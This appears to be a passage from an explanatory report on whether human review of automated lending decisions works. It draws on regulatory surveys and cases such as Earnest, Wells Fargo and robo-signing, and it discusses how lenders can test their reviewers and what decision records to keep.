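Official surveys cover many more firms. The latest is the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a joint survey with the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates how UK financial firms behave. According to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), 86 percent of the 196 respondents used AI. Of the 105 firms that answered the full survey, 80 percent had deployed AI agents, systems that can carry out multi-step tasks. Most of these agents supported decisions that people made and carried out. Only about two firms (2 percent) had agents with broad autonomy.

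Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) adds that firms were reluctant to let agents make high-impact decisions, such as approving customer outcomes. Fewer than 10 percent expected agents to make such decisions, even counting planned deployments.

The 2 percent in the 2024 survey was a share of AI uses rather than of firms, so it is not comparable. The mix of respondents and the scope of the questions also changed.

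Some systems, like the one at Dana's bank, decide most cases and leave critical or ambiguous ones to people. Their share is a more useful figure for lending. In 2024, firms said that 24 percent of their AI uses with some automated decision-making worked this way, or about 13 percent of all their AI uses.

These figures cover uses as different as fraud detection and office work, and none is specific to credit. Firms may not count a simple rule-based engine like those at the German banks as AI. A firm could also report that a credit system has human oversight even if the system decides 95 percent of applications alone. The share of systems with a person involved is therefore a poor guide to the share of applicants whose files a person reads.

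European bank supervisors have looked at credit scoring more directly. *AI's impact on banking* (Singh, Schupbach and colleagues, 2025) reports that European banks' use of AI, including for credit scoring, rose strongly between 2023 and 2024. After 13 workshops, the European Central Bank (ECB) concluded that a "human in the loop" remained central to banks' processes, including credit scoring. This supports the German interviews, but it does not show how often the human changes a decision.

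Regulators seem aware that human review can become a formality. According to National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services*, the FCA published examples of good practice in October 2026 that included keeping human oversight meaningful and not treating it as a box-ticking exercise. The FCA also found that some firms had no formal process for testing and challenging their uses of AI. Human involvement may also become harder to maintain. Participants at roundtables with the Bank of England (2026) discussed how the spread of AI agents challenges the whole idea of a human in the loop.

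### Earnest and its underwriters' discretion

Earnest, an American student loan company, agreed to pay $2.5 million in a settlement that Massachusetts announced in July 2025. The Massachusetts Attorney General's *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025) describes the case as mainly about AI models that could harm Black, Hispanic and non-citizen applicants. But the allegations in the settlement itself, the Attorney General's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, begin with the people who overrode those models. Earnest denies the allegations.

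Earnest's models scored applicants and recommended whether to lend and at what interest rate. Under the company's written policy, a senior credit officer or a credit committee had to approve any exception. The Attorney General alleged that, in practice, underwriters could override both the decision and the interest rate until 2018. Earnest had no written policy on how to make exceptions and no practice for recording them. Underwriters had a five-page list of factors to consider, but no policy on how to weigh them.

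An underwriter could, for example, offer better terms to someone with a job at a top law firm even if the rate based on the model's score would have been higher. A single adjustment could move an application above or below the approval threshold. In internal messages, underwriters were sometimes unsure whether to approve or decline an application. Staff also discussed individual underwriters' biases in these messages and worried that some were misapplying the adjustments. The Attorney General alleged that some applicants with similar finances got different results.

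These underwriters did not just rubber-stamp the model's recommendations. They could see the applicant's details and the recommendation, and could in practice depart from it, so they would meet much of the legal definition of a human reviewer. But without a record of the exceptions, Earnest could not have known whether its underwriters disagreed with the model more often when it was wrong. The settlement does not give the number of overrides or affected applicants, and the Attorney General did not allege that the underwriters predicted repayment worse than the model did.

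The underwriters' judgments may also have continued to affect lending after their discretion ended. The Attorney General alleged that Earnest designed a later model for new student loans at least partly to replicate its earlier refinancing decisions. If a model reproduces a reviewer's habits, the reviewer will find its recommendations sensible and have little reason to question them. The model and the reviewer will then make the same mistakes, even though they look like independent checks.

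Other Earnest employees had too little information. When they declined an applicant manually, they chose the reasons for the decline notice from a menu. If the real reason wasn't on it, they picked another one. Earnest also used a model to generate reasons automatically, but it sometimes failed to produce a specific one. An employee then had to work out the underwriting model's reason for declining the applicant "without insight as to why". Someone in that position can't judge whether the decline was right, even if they can complete the form.

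Some applicants never reached an underwriter. Until June 2023, an automatic rule turned away non-citizens without permanent residence (a green card) before they could submit a full application, so better reviewers would not have helped them.

A state investigation of Earnest's underwriting and advertising uncovered the problems. According to the Massachusetts Attorney General, Earnest had not tested its underwriters' decisions for discrimination. If it still uses human underwriting, it must now train the underwriters, check their decisions every year for compliance with fair lending law, and document every decision. It does not have to measure whether their overrides improve on the model, though it could for approved loans, because it must also keep each model's prediction alongside the loan's repayment history.

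### The Wells Fargo loan modification tool

A reviewer may also accept a wrong result because the error is in a figure that looks reasonable. Wells Fargo used an underwriting tool to decide which struggling homeowners qualified for a mortgage modification, a change to the loan's terms that makes repayment easier. The tool overestimated foreclosure lawyers' fees.

In August 2018 Wells Fargo disclosed that it had failed to grant loan modifications to about 625 customers who qualified, and had foreclosed on about 400 of them (Fortune, *Wells Fargo May Have Accidentally Foreclosed 400 Homes*, 2018). By November the bank had raised these figures to 870 customers and about 545 foreclosures (Fortune, 2018). Some of those foreclosures may have been unavoidable, since some borrowers fall behind again after a modification.

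The bank's description of the error doesn't make clear what its employees could see or whether they were supposed to check the fees. An invented example shows how such an error could get past a careful person. Suppose a tool adds legal fees to the debt and offers a 30-year modification at 4 percent interest if the new payment is no more than 31 percent of income. A homeowner earns $3,100 a month, so the limit is $961. With the correct fees, the debt is $200,000 and the payment is $955, so the homeowner qualifies. If the tool overstates the fees by $3,000, the payment becomes $969 and the tool turns the homeowner down.

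A reviewer who recalculated the payment from the debt on the screen would also get $969. To find the mistake, the reviewer would have to compare the fees with the lawyers' bills or the maximum the rules allowed. More time would help only if the reviewer used it to check the fees.

The errors were also spread thinly, with 870 cases over about eight years, or roughly nine a month across a very large bank. An employee might have seen one or two in a career, with nothing to connect them. Someone who compared hundreds of fee calculations would have been much more likely to notice a pattern.

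Wells Fargo says it found the problem through an internal review of the tool, according to a bank filing that a law firm quotes in *Wells Fargo Revises Estimate*. The first error affected accounts in foreclosure between April 2010 and October 2015, when the bank corrected it. A wider review then found related errors in the maximum allowable fees. These errors continued until the bank introduced new controls in April 2018. The bank published its first count almost three years after correcting the first error, and that count was too low.

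### Robo-signing in 2010

American mortgage companies provided a plainer example of mass sign-off, although it involved foreclosures rather than credit applications. In many states, a company must go to court to foreclose, and it often submits an affidavit in which an employee confirms the debt under oath and claims personal knowledge of the facts. In 2010 it emerged that employees at several large companies had been signing these affidavits in bulk without checking them, a practice that became known as robo-signing.

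The best-known signer, Jeffrey Stephan of GMAC Mortgage, estimated in sworn testimony that he signed as many as 10,000 foreclosure documents a month. A full-time employee works about 10,000 minutes a month, so at that rate he had about one minute for each document. Sam, with 140 files a day, has about three minutes for each.

Stephan's employer held the loan records needed to check the affidavits, but he testified in a Maine case that he generally knew little about an affidavit's contents beyond the figures, the borrower's name and whether he had authority to sign. Other employees had prepared the documents, and his job was to process them without delay. The wording was the same whether or not he had checked an affidavit carefully, so each one still looked like evidence of a careful check.

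Homeowners' lawyers exposed the practice by questioning signers under oath. Many homeowners never contest a foreclosure, so a court would usually have had no reason to doubt the signature. In 2012, five of the largest mortgage companies agreed to a $25 billion settlement with the federal government and 49 states over this and other foreclosure abuses.

Robo-signing shows that a company can organise thousands of human approvals that involve almost no examination. It is weaker evidence about how many wrong foreclosures resulted, because an unread affidavit can still be accurate, just as a rubber-stamped decline can be correct. The companies maintained that most of the borrowers were in default.

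### Why successful reviews stay out of sight

When a reviewer corrects a mistyped income before the bank sends its decision, the applicant gets the loan and may never know anything went wrong. Regulators have nothing to investigate, and newspapers have nothing to report. If the reviewer misses the mistake, someone may discover it later.

Suppose 100 lenders each have one serious software error. Reviewers have a 70 percent chance of catching it at 80 of the lenders and a 10 percent chance at the other 20. On average, reviewers catch 58 errors and miss 42. If outsiders discover one in six of the missed errors, the public hears about seven. Review failed in all seven of these cases, even though reviewers caught most of the errors overall. Four of the seven are at lenders with the better reviewers, because there are more of those lenders.

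Public cases could also make review look more effective than it is, since 35 of the missed errors in this example remain hidden. A small number of public cases is reassuring only if outsiders usually find out about failures, and they probably do not when applicants are wrongly declined.

Some failures are also much more likely to become public than others. Wells Fargo could find its affected customers because the same calculation error had affected them all. Massachusetts had internal messages from Earnest, and homeowners' lawyers could question the people who had signed the affidavits. The Apple Card inquiry and the Hamburg fine were largely about how lenders explained their decisions. A reviewer's one-off mistake, such as misreading a self-employed applicant's accounts, will probably never appear in a case like these.

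Interviews have nearly the opposite bias. Bankers remember the couple whose severance payment the software could not interpret, because someone noticed the problem and approved the loan. They can't describe the applicants whose unusual circumstances nobody noticed. To estimate how often review succeeds, a lender needs a sample of ordinary decisions, including those nobody complained about, and someone who can independently establish which were right.

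## How a lender can test its reviewers

A manager who suspects rubber-stamping will probably look first at how often reviewers agree with the engine, but that figure is a poor guide. In the earlier example of a wide referral band, the engine was wrong about 8 percent of referred applications and reviewers corrected 43 percent of its errors. Proper overrides therefore made up only

0.08 × 0.43 = 3.4 percent

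of cases. If those reviewers had made no wrongful overrides, they would have agreed with the engine almost 97 percent of the time while catching nearly half its mistakes.

The invented team agreed with about 92 percent of the recommendations, because it also reversed some that were right. A perfect reviewer, who corrected every error and nothing else, would have agreed with 92 percent too. That reviewer would have removed all 160 errors that week, whereas the team added 23.

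Agreement is even less informative when the engine is very accurate. If the engine is wrong in one case in 100, a perfect reviewer agrees with it 99 percent of the time, and one who accepts every recommendation without opening a file agrees 100 percent of the time. A reviewer who catches 43 percent of that engine's errors and never reverses a correct recommendation has an 81 percent chance of agreeing with 50 recommendations in a row.

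### Override rates by reviewer and reason

Breaking down the override rate makes it more useful. According to the OCC's handbook booklet on credit card lending, banks typically track overrides by reason, sales channel, analyst and score band. If one reviewer declines 15 percent of the self-employed applicants whom the engine would approve, and colleagues decline 4 percent, a manager can ask about that specific difference.

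The reasons also have to be specific enough for an auditor to check against the file, such as "payslip contradicts stated income" rather than "miscellaneous". *Model Management Best Practices*, advice from the credit score developer FICO, recommends a reason code for every override and discourages codes such as "general".

Reviewers may override at different rates because they receive different files. According to the OCC, some banks use scores to divide applications between senior and junior underwriters, so a senior underwriter may override more often only because the cases are harder. Override rates also vary by chance. A reviewer whose long-run rate is 5 percent will usually make between one and nine overrides in 100 files.

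Overrides can also happen where the lender doesn't count them. In the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco collection, the researcher Dan Immergluck warned that mortgage brokers might make discretionary exceptions themselves, leaving the lender with few or no overrides.

Setting a target for the override rate would make it a less reliable measure, since a reviewer can raise it by reversing sound recommendations. The OCC notes that banks generally limit overrides in both directions, but a reviewer who has nearly reached the limit by mid-month has a reason to leave the next error uncorrected.

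### Review time and opened documents

If the system logs what reviewers open, a lender can find some rubber-stamping without knowing which decisions were wrong. Suppose the engine refers 300 applications because the stated income differs from the payslip, and reviewers confirm 90 of them without opening the payslip. The reviewers did not resolve the discrepancy in those 90 applications.

This test is better at showing that a check did not happen than that it did. A reviewer can open a payslip without reading it, or leave a file open while doing something else. A short review can also be adequate, because some discrepancies are quick to resolve. A lender should therefore compare the time spent and the documents opened with the reason for the referral, instead of setting one minimum for every file. If reviewers learn that the lender measures their time, some will probably keep files open longer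 without checking them more carefully.

### Planted cases

A lender can measure the detection rate by planting cases with known errors among the ordinary referrals. For example, it could take an old application, record two weeks' pay as a full month's, leave the correct payslip in the file and let the engine recommend a decline. The reviewer should not be able to tell the planted file from the others, and the lender has to withdraw it before a decision letter goes out or a loan is made.

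The result is less precise than it looks. With *n* planted errors and a true detection rate *d*, the standard error is

√(*d*(1 − *d*)/*n*) = √(0.43 × 0.57/50) = 0.07,

or 7 percentage points for 50 cases. A reviewer who really catches 43 percent of errors would usually score somewhere between 29 and 57 percent. Halving the standard error takes 200 cases. For the difference between two reviewers tested on 50 cases each, the standard error is about 10 points, so a manager should not conclude much from scores of 38 and 52 percent.

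Pooling results from eight reviewers, each with 50 different files, would lower the standard error of the team's average to about 2.5 points. If all eight see the same 50 files, the average will also depend on how hard those files happen to be.

The test also needs files on which the engine is correct, because otherwise a reviewer who overrides everything would get a perfect score. When 8 percent of recommendations are wrong, raising the wrongful override rate by 1 percentage point does as much harm as lowering the detection rate by 11.5 points, because there are 11.5 times as many correct recommendations as wrong ones. Fifty files with correct recommendations are too few to measure the wrongful override rate precisely. If the true rate is 5 percent, the standard error is 3 points, as large as the gap between the 2 and 5 percent assumed for the narrow and wide bands.

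In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to AI models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. The test had two of the limits above, because Litvak did not measure false alarms and does not know whether the planted errors resemble those in real papers. A lender won't know whether its planted errors resemble real ones either, because it can plant only the kinds of error it has already thought of.

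All seven errors that every system missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted something from a paper. People may not share that weakness. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a paper on automated checks of clinical notes, cites an experiment by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients. The physicians caught between a quarter and a third of the planted errors, and did about as well on omissions as on factual mistakes. Their catch rate was lower than the invented 43 percent, although checking a message to a patient is different work from checking a loan file.

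### A second decision without the engine's answer

A lender can test whether reviewers notice a mistake by planting a case that contains one. It can also find out how much the engine's answer influences reviewers by having a second reviewer decide the same application without seeing the engine's answer.

Suppose a lender does this for 400 recommendations, and a third person then checks every file against the documents and finds that the engine was wrong 32 times.

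| | Reviewers who saw the recommendation | Reviewers who did not |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions that differed from the engine's | 30 | 100 |
| Engine's errors avoided | 14 | 24 |
| Right recommendations contradicted | 16 | 76 |
| Wrong decisions in total | 34 | 84 |

The recommendation clearly influenced the first group, which avoided 14 of the engine's errors, while the second group avoided 24. But the second group also made far more mistakes of its own. A lender that looked only at the gap between 30 and 100 might therefore try to reduce an influence that was mostly helpful. Neither group improved on the engine, which made 32 wrong decisions alone.

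The third person's check makes the comparison informative, but it takes a lot of time. At 20 minutes a file, the second and third readings would take about 267 hours. A lender could save time by checking only the files on which people disagreed, but it would miss every error that the engine and both reviewers all made. The second reviewer should also start from the documents to avoid repeating a data entry error.

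Independent decisions are particularly useful when the engine has left something out. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper about legal work, points out that an AI-drafted document does not show which material fact is missing, so a lawyer can find the gap only by redoing the work. A reviewer of the German couple's application would likewise have had to look beyond the form to learn of the severance payment.

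In an open referral, which comes without a recommendation, the lender can hide the score instead. If reviewers approve Dana's application when they can't see her score of 668 and decline it when they can, the score is influencing their decisions more than the bank may realise.

### Random assignment of cases

If software assigns cases at random, reviewers get similar mixes, and large differences in their decisions must come from the reviewers. This takes little extra effort, because most lenders already use software to assign cases. But the lender can't reserve hard cases for senior staff, at least among those in the test.

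Random assignment also makes repayment data more useful. Suppose two reviewers, Robin and Alex, are each randomly assigned 1,000 applications that the automated system recommended declining. Robin approves 40 and Alex approves 140. Two years later, 4 of Robin's borrowers and 19 of Alex's have defaulted. Alex made 100 more loans than Robin and had 15 more defaults. If the lender loses money on such loans when more than 12 percent default, Alex was probably too lenient. The lender also has some evidence of how often the kind of applicant Robin turned down would default.

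Chance could easily move that 15 percent by five points in either direction. The calculation also assumes that Alex would have approved everyone Robin did, plus some others. That assumption fails if Robin is good at reading self-employed applicants' accounts while Alex favours people from the same province, as some of the Chinese loan officers did. Alex's extra defaults would then be weak evidence about the people Robin declined.

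### Repayment on overridden loans

The OCC recommends comparing low-side overrides with loans in the lowest passing score band. It notes that loans approved below the cut-off often perform worse than those that barely passed. In theory, the best overrides just below the cut-off should perform better, presumably because the reviewer picked them for some strength that the score missed.

The OCC's example of a tracking report shows how little data a lender may have for testing its reviewers. The report does not give the cut-off, but the approval rate falls from 89 percent for scores of 650 to 674 to 15 percent for scores of 625 to 649, which suggests a cut-off of about 650. In the higher band, 5 percent of the loans went bad, compared with 8 percent in the lower band. But the lower band had only 60 loans, of which about five went bad, and two fewer would have brought its rate down to 5 percent.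 Only two loans were made at scores below 600, and both went bad.

Comparing the loans reviewers approved with those in the next score band tests whether they were as safe as other loans the lender makes, but it doesn't test the reviewers' skill. Suppose 12 percent of all applicants scoring 625 to 649 would default. Reviewers who pick 60 of them with an 8 percent default rate have chosen well, even though their loans default more often than those just above the cut-off. To test the reviewers' skill, the lender would need to know the 12 percent figure, which it can't observe without lending to people it declined.

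Loan results are slow to arrive. The OCC says a "bad" loan is usually one more than 60 or 90 days overdue, and that scores predict behaviour over six months to two years. By then the reviewer may have left, and the bank may have changed its decision engine.

### Applicants who never got a loan

Repayment data cover only two of the four possible results of a recommendation.

| Engine recommends | Reviewer decides | What the lender learns about repayment |
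|---|---|---|
| Approve | Approve | Whether the borrower repaid |
| Approve | Decline | Nothing |
| Decline | Approve | Whether the borrower repaid |
| Decline | Decline | Nothing |

A lender has repayment data only for the loans it makes. It can therefore see the wrong approval recommendations its reviewers missed and the wrong decline recommendations they overturned, but not the wrong approvals they caught or the wrong declines they accepted. This means it can't use repayment data to calculate what share of either kind of error its reviewers catch, and the remedies are all partial.

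One test is to approve a small random sample of the applicants whom both the engine and the reviewer would decline. Suppose a lender approves 100 of them for loans of $5,000 each. Twenty default, costing the lender $3,000 each, and the other 80 earn it $400 each, so the test costs $28,000. The lender would break even at a default rate of about 12 percent, so the declines were right on the whole. But the 20 percent default rate has a standard error of 4 percentage points, and the lender can't learn from the test which of the 80 good borrowers a better reviewer would have recognised.

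The FDIC (2024), which insures deposits at US banks and supervises many of them, criticizes such tests in a credit card manual whose text dates from 2007. It describes lending to people who would otherwise be rejected, purely to improve models, as "cost-prohibitive and potentially detrimental". Such tests can also harm borrowers, because defaulting damages their credit records. US card issuers must consider whether applicants can afford the minimum payments, so they cannot approve people entirely at random.

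FICO suggests a narrower version, in which the lender approves a small portion of the applicants whose scores passed but whom reviewers wanted to decline. This should cost less, since these applicants scored as acceptable risks, and it tests the reviewers' judgment directly. If they default no more often than other borrowers with the same scores, the reviewers' objections did little to predict default.

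A lender can also check how declined applicants repay other debts, if it can lawfully obtain the data. Someone who borrowed $12,000 elsewhere and repaid it might have been a good customer. But the other lender may have known something favourable about the applicant, or charged a higher rate that made default more likely. People whom every lender declined have no comparable loan to check, and a wrong decline probably matters most for them.

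The statistical estimates that most lenders use instead, known as reject inference, are a poor way to test reviewers. If the estimates come from the same data as the engine's score, they will tend to support the engine's decision over the reviewer's.

### What supervisors ask lenders to track

Banks in the European Union that use their own risk ratings to calculate how much capital they need must document when people may override a rating and who approves the override. They must also analyse how the overridden loans perform, including the results of each person's overrides. These requirements are in Article 172(3) of the Capital Requirements Regulation, which the EBA, the EU's banking authority, quotes in an answer to a bank's question.

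That comes close to testing individual reviewers, but a rating is a risk grade, so an override may change the bank's capital calculation without changing the decision to lend. And because the rule concerns the performance of loans, the bank can't use it to learn whether declined applicants would have repaid.

In the United States, the OCC's *Credit Scoring Models* (1997) told bank managers to review reports on how overrides performed, and listed excessive overrides among the problems its examiners had found. Its replacement, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), does not mention overrides in its passages on validation and monitoring. It recommends comparing results with predictions to evaluate expert judgment, but only the judgment used to design a model.

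Under the FDIC's manual, examiners review the number and types of overrides, verify that management reads the reports and tracks performance, and look for any effect on loan quality. The FDIC considers a high volume of overrides equivalent to having no cut-off score, though it accepts a temporary rise while a bank gets used to a new system.

These warnings are only about too many overrides, which makes sense if the main worry is a loan officer who ignores a good score. But a bank whose reviewers never disagree with the engine would have very little to put in its override report, and an examiner might take that as a good sign.

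In November 2026 the OCC issued a framework for examining banks' use of AI, which it now calls "super intelligence". PYMNTS's *OCC Gives Bank Examiners a New Playbook for Reviewing AI* (2026), drawing on a law firm's analysis, reports that someone who just clicks "approve" does not count as real oversight. Examiners will also want proof that a bank's safety checks keep working over time, which a lender could provide with planted cases. But the framework sets no enforceable standards, and Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026) explains that it targets generative AI and autonomous agents, not traditional models. It probably would not cover the scoring engine at Dana's bank.

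### Second-review programmes

The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's 2003 collection on second reviews contains advice from outside contributors, not Fed policy. Their main concern was discrimination. Immergluck cited the Deposit Guaranty case, in which a lender had favoured non-minority applicants in its overrides.

Kevin Stein wanted written override rules, reasons in every file, and a few senior staff with authority to override. Reviewers would read the whole file and consider evidence that the score leaves out, such as rent and utility payments. The lender would later examine every loan that had gone through second review to check for unequal effects on different groups.

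Restricting authority to a few senior staff should make decisions more consistent, but it has drawbacks that Stein did not discuss. The reviewer who first reads the file may be unable to correct an error, and the senior staff may have a long queue. The restriction would also be hard to reconcile with the UK regulator's draft guidance that reviewers should have the authority to change decisions.

Michael LaCour-Little suggested treating review as a quality-control problem. The lender samples real transactions, calculates the defect rate, reports it to management and responds with training, coaching or, for repeated violations, sanctions. This method suits the review of automated credit decisions well if the sample includes files on which the reviewer agreed with the engine. In the wide-band example, reviewers agreed with 1,839 recommendations, of which 91 were wrong. An auditor who checked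 200 of those files would expect to find about ten missed errors. By also checking the overrides, the lender could estimate the share of real errors that reviewers catch, at least among those that the documents can prove.

At Fifth Third Bank, a committee met weekly to review denials of minority applicants. It included the head of the mortgage business and staff from compliance and community affairs. The bank also held a fair lending audit at least twice a year. Such a committee can correct wrong denials, but its members know that each application was denied and may be inclined to defend that decision. Mixing in some approved files and hiding the first decision on all of them would make the second review a better test of the first.

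### Whether testing changes what reviewers do

Measuring reviewers may improve their work, or it may only lead them to try to look good on whatever is measured. Fifth Third's Chris Aldridge reported that the bank's denial rate for African American applicants in its home market was 25 percent lower than that of lenders as a whole. That is encouraging, but the figure alone doesn't show how much the second reviews contributed, because the bank had also set lending goals for each neighbourhood, trained its staff and marketed to underserved areas.

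The Chinese small-business lender that decided to evaluate loan officers partly on defaults provides more detailed, though still weak, evidence. Officers seem to have responded to the measure. Favouritism appeared to shrink, but decisions at peak hours got worse.

Airport security offers a closer parallel to planted cases. Scanner software inserts images of fictional weapons into X-rays of real bags and immediately tells screeners whether they spotted them. This should help partly because people in laboratory search tasks miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. If Sam's engine is wrong on 1 percent of 140 files a day, Sam sees one or two errors daily. Adding three planted errors would roughly triple that number and take Sam about nine minutes to review.

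Spotting the outline of a knife is quicker and more visual than judging two years of accounts, so the benefit may not carry over to credit review. Reviewers who expect more errors may also override more correct recommendations. A lender could test both possibilities by planting cases for a random half of its reviewers, then comparing how often each half catches errors and overrides correct recommendations on a separate set of test files.

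## What must be recorded to reconstruct a past decision

A lender can't know in advance which decisions an applicant will dispute or an examiner will question. By then, the reviewer may have forgotten the file or left the company, so the lender has to answer from the decision record, which is everything it stored about that decision. Reconstruction means using the record to show how the lender reached the decision and, where possible, rerunning it to get the same result.

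Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, proposed that organisations build automated decision processes so that others can review them later. They took the idea from English administrative law, in which courts mostly examine how a public body reached a decision rather than whether it was right. An explanation of the model covers only part of the decision process. Problems can also come from how an organisation chose its data, bought its software or trained its staff, so Cobbe and her co-authors recommend keeping records at every stage, from commissioning the system to investigating complaints about it.

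### Understanding, explaining and rerunning a decision

Before the lender sends its answer, a reviewer needs to understand the application well enough to change the result. This requires the applicant's documents, the figures the engine used, and the rule or factor that led to the referral. The model's source code would not help a reviewer who has three minutes for each file.

To explain a decision to the applicant afterwards, the lender needs evidence of the reasons it had at the time. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) points out that when a US lender uses a scoring system, its decline notice may cite as reasons only factors the lender actually scored, and must include every principal reason. The lender therefore needs to keep the reasons as it first calculated them and the values behind them, but it doesn't need to rerun the model.

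An auditor who wants to rerun a past decision needs, among other things, the original inputs and working copies of the software. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll et al., 2017), a law review article by computer scientists and lawyers, argues that each decision should be reproducible from the decision policy and the inputs. It also calls for evidence that the organisation applied the same policy to everyone and set that policy before it knew who the applicants were.

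A successful rerun of a decision may not help the applicant. If a clerk mistyped the income, the engine will get the same wrong figure and decline the application again, which shows only that it followed its rules. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) similarly argues that many existing logs hold enough data to replay a decision but too little to judge whether the process was appropriate.

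Conversely, *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* (Han, 2026) gives the example of a bank that has an accurate explanation for a mortgage denial but no longer has the systems needed to reproduce the decision.

### The contents of the record

| Item | What to keep | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Application data | Every field as submitted, and each later correction with its author | An auditor can't tell the applicant's mistake from a clerk's |
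| Bureau report | The full report as it stood that day | A new report shows different debts |
| Derived variables | Each calculated value and the code that produced it | Nobody can trace a debt ratio back to the payments in it |
| Model | A working copy, its version number, and the software and hardware settings | A rerun uses a different model, or rounds numbers differently |
| Policy rules and cut-offs | The complete set in force at the time | An auditor judges an old score by a new cut-off |
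| Score and reasons | The unrounded score, the reasons, and the method that produced them | The lender has to work out the reasons later |
| Reviewer's screen | The figures, recommendation, warnings and summaries on display | An auditor assumes the reviewer saw a warning that wasn't there |
| Documents | The files themselves, and a log of who opened which | A real check and a rubber stamp look the same |
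| Times | When each document arrived, when the reviewer opened the file and decided, and when someone wrote each entry | Nobody can tell whether the evidence came before the decision |
| Reviewer's action and reasons | The decision and the reviewer's own reasons, entered at the time | The lender can't tell what the reviewer added to the engine's result |

What the reviewer's screen showed is probably the easiest item to overlook. Cobbe and her co-authors recommend recording what information a system presents to its users and how. They also insist on recording "what actually occurs", because daily practice often differs from written procedures. For example, a bank's manual might still include an instruction to look for a yellow flag on uncertain scores a month after a software update removed the flag.

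Derived variables can also hide information. Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, trained a model on a public dataset of 32,581 loan applications. One of the model's inputs was a loan grade that reflected the applicant's credit history. The model relied heavily on the grade and hardly used the separate field for past defaults. An explanation that named only the grade would describe the model accurately but leave out the default that had lowered the grade. To find that default, an auditor would need to know how the lender calculated the grade.

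A lender may have to combine records from several systems to get all of this. *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (2026) reviews more than 25 formats for logging automated decisions and finds none that combines the context, the decision logic, human overrides and timing. If the engine, the document store and the reviewer's software keep separate logs, those logs need a shared application number and synchronized clocks. Otherwise an auditor may not be able to tell whether the reviewer opened a payslip before or after deciding.

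A record can contain every required field and still not be useful. Brandes (2026) argues in *Record Sufficiency* that a reader should be able to use a record to explain a decision, know its limits, work through it again and challenge it. Brandes made 164 altered copies of three invented records, each with one defect, and ran an automatic format check on them. The check rejected every copy that lacked a required field and accepted all the others, including one in which the rule, the limits and the way to appeal were blank. A false record can also pass, because software that has only the record can't compare it with what happened.

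The record must include the loan and the policy that a decision applied to, because the lender may use the decision again. Declining Dana for a $12,000 unsecured loan under one month's policy doesn't establish that she would be a bad borrower. If the record contains only the word "declined", someone who later trains a model on past decisions may treat her as one.

### A loan declined in March and disputed in November

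Suppose a reviewer at the bank turned Dana down in March and she disputes the decision in November. The bank tells reviewers to decline applicants whose housing costs and debt payments exceed 43 percent of their income. It counted $1,000 a month for housing, $320 for a car loan, $250 for credit cards and $400 for the new loan, against an income of $4,000:

(1,000 + 320 + 250 + 400) / 4,000 = 49 percent.

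Dana had paid off the car loan in February. The bureau report did not show this yet, but she had uploaded a letter from the car lender with her application. Without the car loan, the ratio was 41 percent.

By November, the bank has replaced its model with one that gives lower scores on average, and it has lowered its cut-offs to match. Dana's finances have changed too.

| | March | November |
|---|---|---|
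| Car loan on the bureau report | $320 a month | Paid off |
| Credit card debt | $10,000 | $11,500 |
| Model | Version 4 | Version 5 |
| Dana's score | 668 | 596 |
| Automatic approval | 700 or above | 660 or above |
| Automatic decline | Below 640 | Below 600 |
| Result | Reviewer declined | Engine would decline |

With the full record, an auditor can run the March data through version 4 and get 668 again. The auditor can also see that the letter arrived before the decision, that the reviewer had the file open for three minutes without opening the letter, and that the reviewer gave the debt ratio as the only reason. That reason was therefore wrong, and the bank had the evidence to correct it.

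The auditor can also remove the car loan and run version 4 again. If the new score is 675, the application would still have gone to a reviewer, who might have declined it for another reason. The full record therefore doesn't prove that Dana should have got the loan, but it is a strong argument for a new review. It also doesn't show why the reviewer skipped the letter.

If the bank kept only the score and the outcome, the auditor knows that Dana scored 668 and that the bank declined her. Her score is above the November cut-off of 660, so the auditor might wrongly conclude that a reviewer overrode an approval. An old policy document with the March cut-offs would correct that mistake, but it would not show which debts the bank counted. Dana could provide her own copy of the letter, but the auditor couldn't tell whether the bank had received it in March.

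An explanation generated in November could be worse than none. If an employee enters Dana's current data, version 5 gives her a score of 596, and an explanation tool might list her credit card debt as the main reason. That would be true of the November score, but it would also make the bank's decision to decline her seem right. Dana might spend a year paying down her cards without learning about the error. Running the tool on the March data wouldn't help either, because it would explain the score of 668, and the reviewer declined her over the debt ratio.

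Brandes argues that reasons written after a decision may be accurate, but that a reader can't tell them from rationalisations. American courts take a similar view of government agencies, which must generally defend a decision on the grounds they gave when they made it. That rule doesn't cover banks, but the same reasoning applies to them, because an employee who explains a decision afterwards already knows the outcome and has an interest in defending it.

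A small change to a model can reverse a credit decision. In an experiment on credit data, Han found that a routine model update moved one applicant's score by only 0.0092, which was enough to cross the cut-off. An auditor with only the new model could not have reproduced the earlier denial.

### Overwritten data and old software

Many databases keep only the latest value. When a customer reports a new salary, the system replaces the old one, and a decision record that only links to the customer's profile will then show an income the engine never used. A lender can avoid this by saving a copy of the inputs with each decision.

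Software needs version control, which means giving every change to the model, the rules or the code its own permanent number and keeping the earlier versions. The number can't help reconstruct a decision if the lender has deleted the model it refers to. An old model may also need old versions of other programs to run. A lender can test its records by using them alone to rerun, say, 200 of last month's decisions. If any come out differently, staff can look for the missing item while they still remember what changed.

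Some programs make random choices, which would normally change on a rerun. Kroll and colleagues recommend generating all of these choices from one starting number, called a seed, and storing the seed so that the program makes the same choices when it is rerun.

The way a computer rounds numbers can change a decision. In *Same Model, Different People*, Zhang and Chu (2026) scored the same records, including mortgage applications from California, with the same models and cut-offs but varied the arithmetic. With strict precision, a small language model made the same 204,204 decisions on three graphics processors as it did in a more precise reference run. A faster setting that rounds more coarsely changed 41 decisions on one processor and 39 on another, all near the cut-off.

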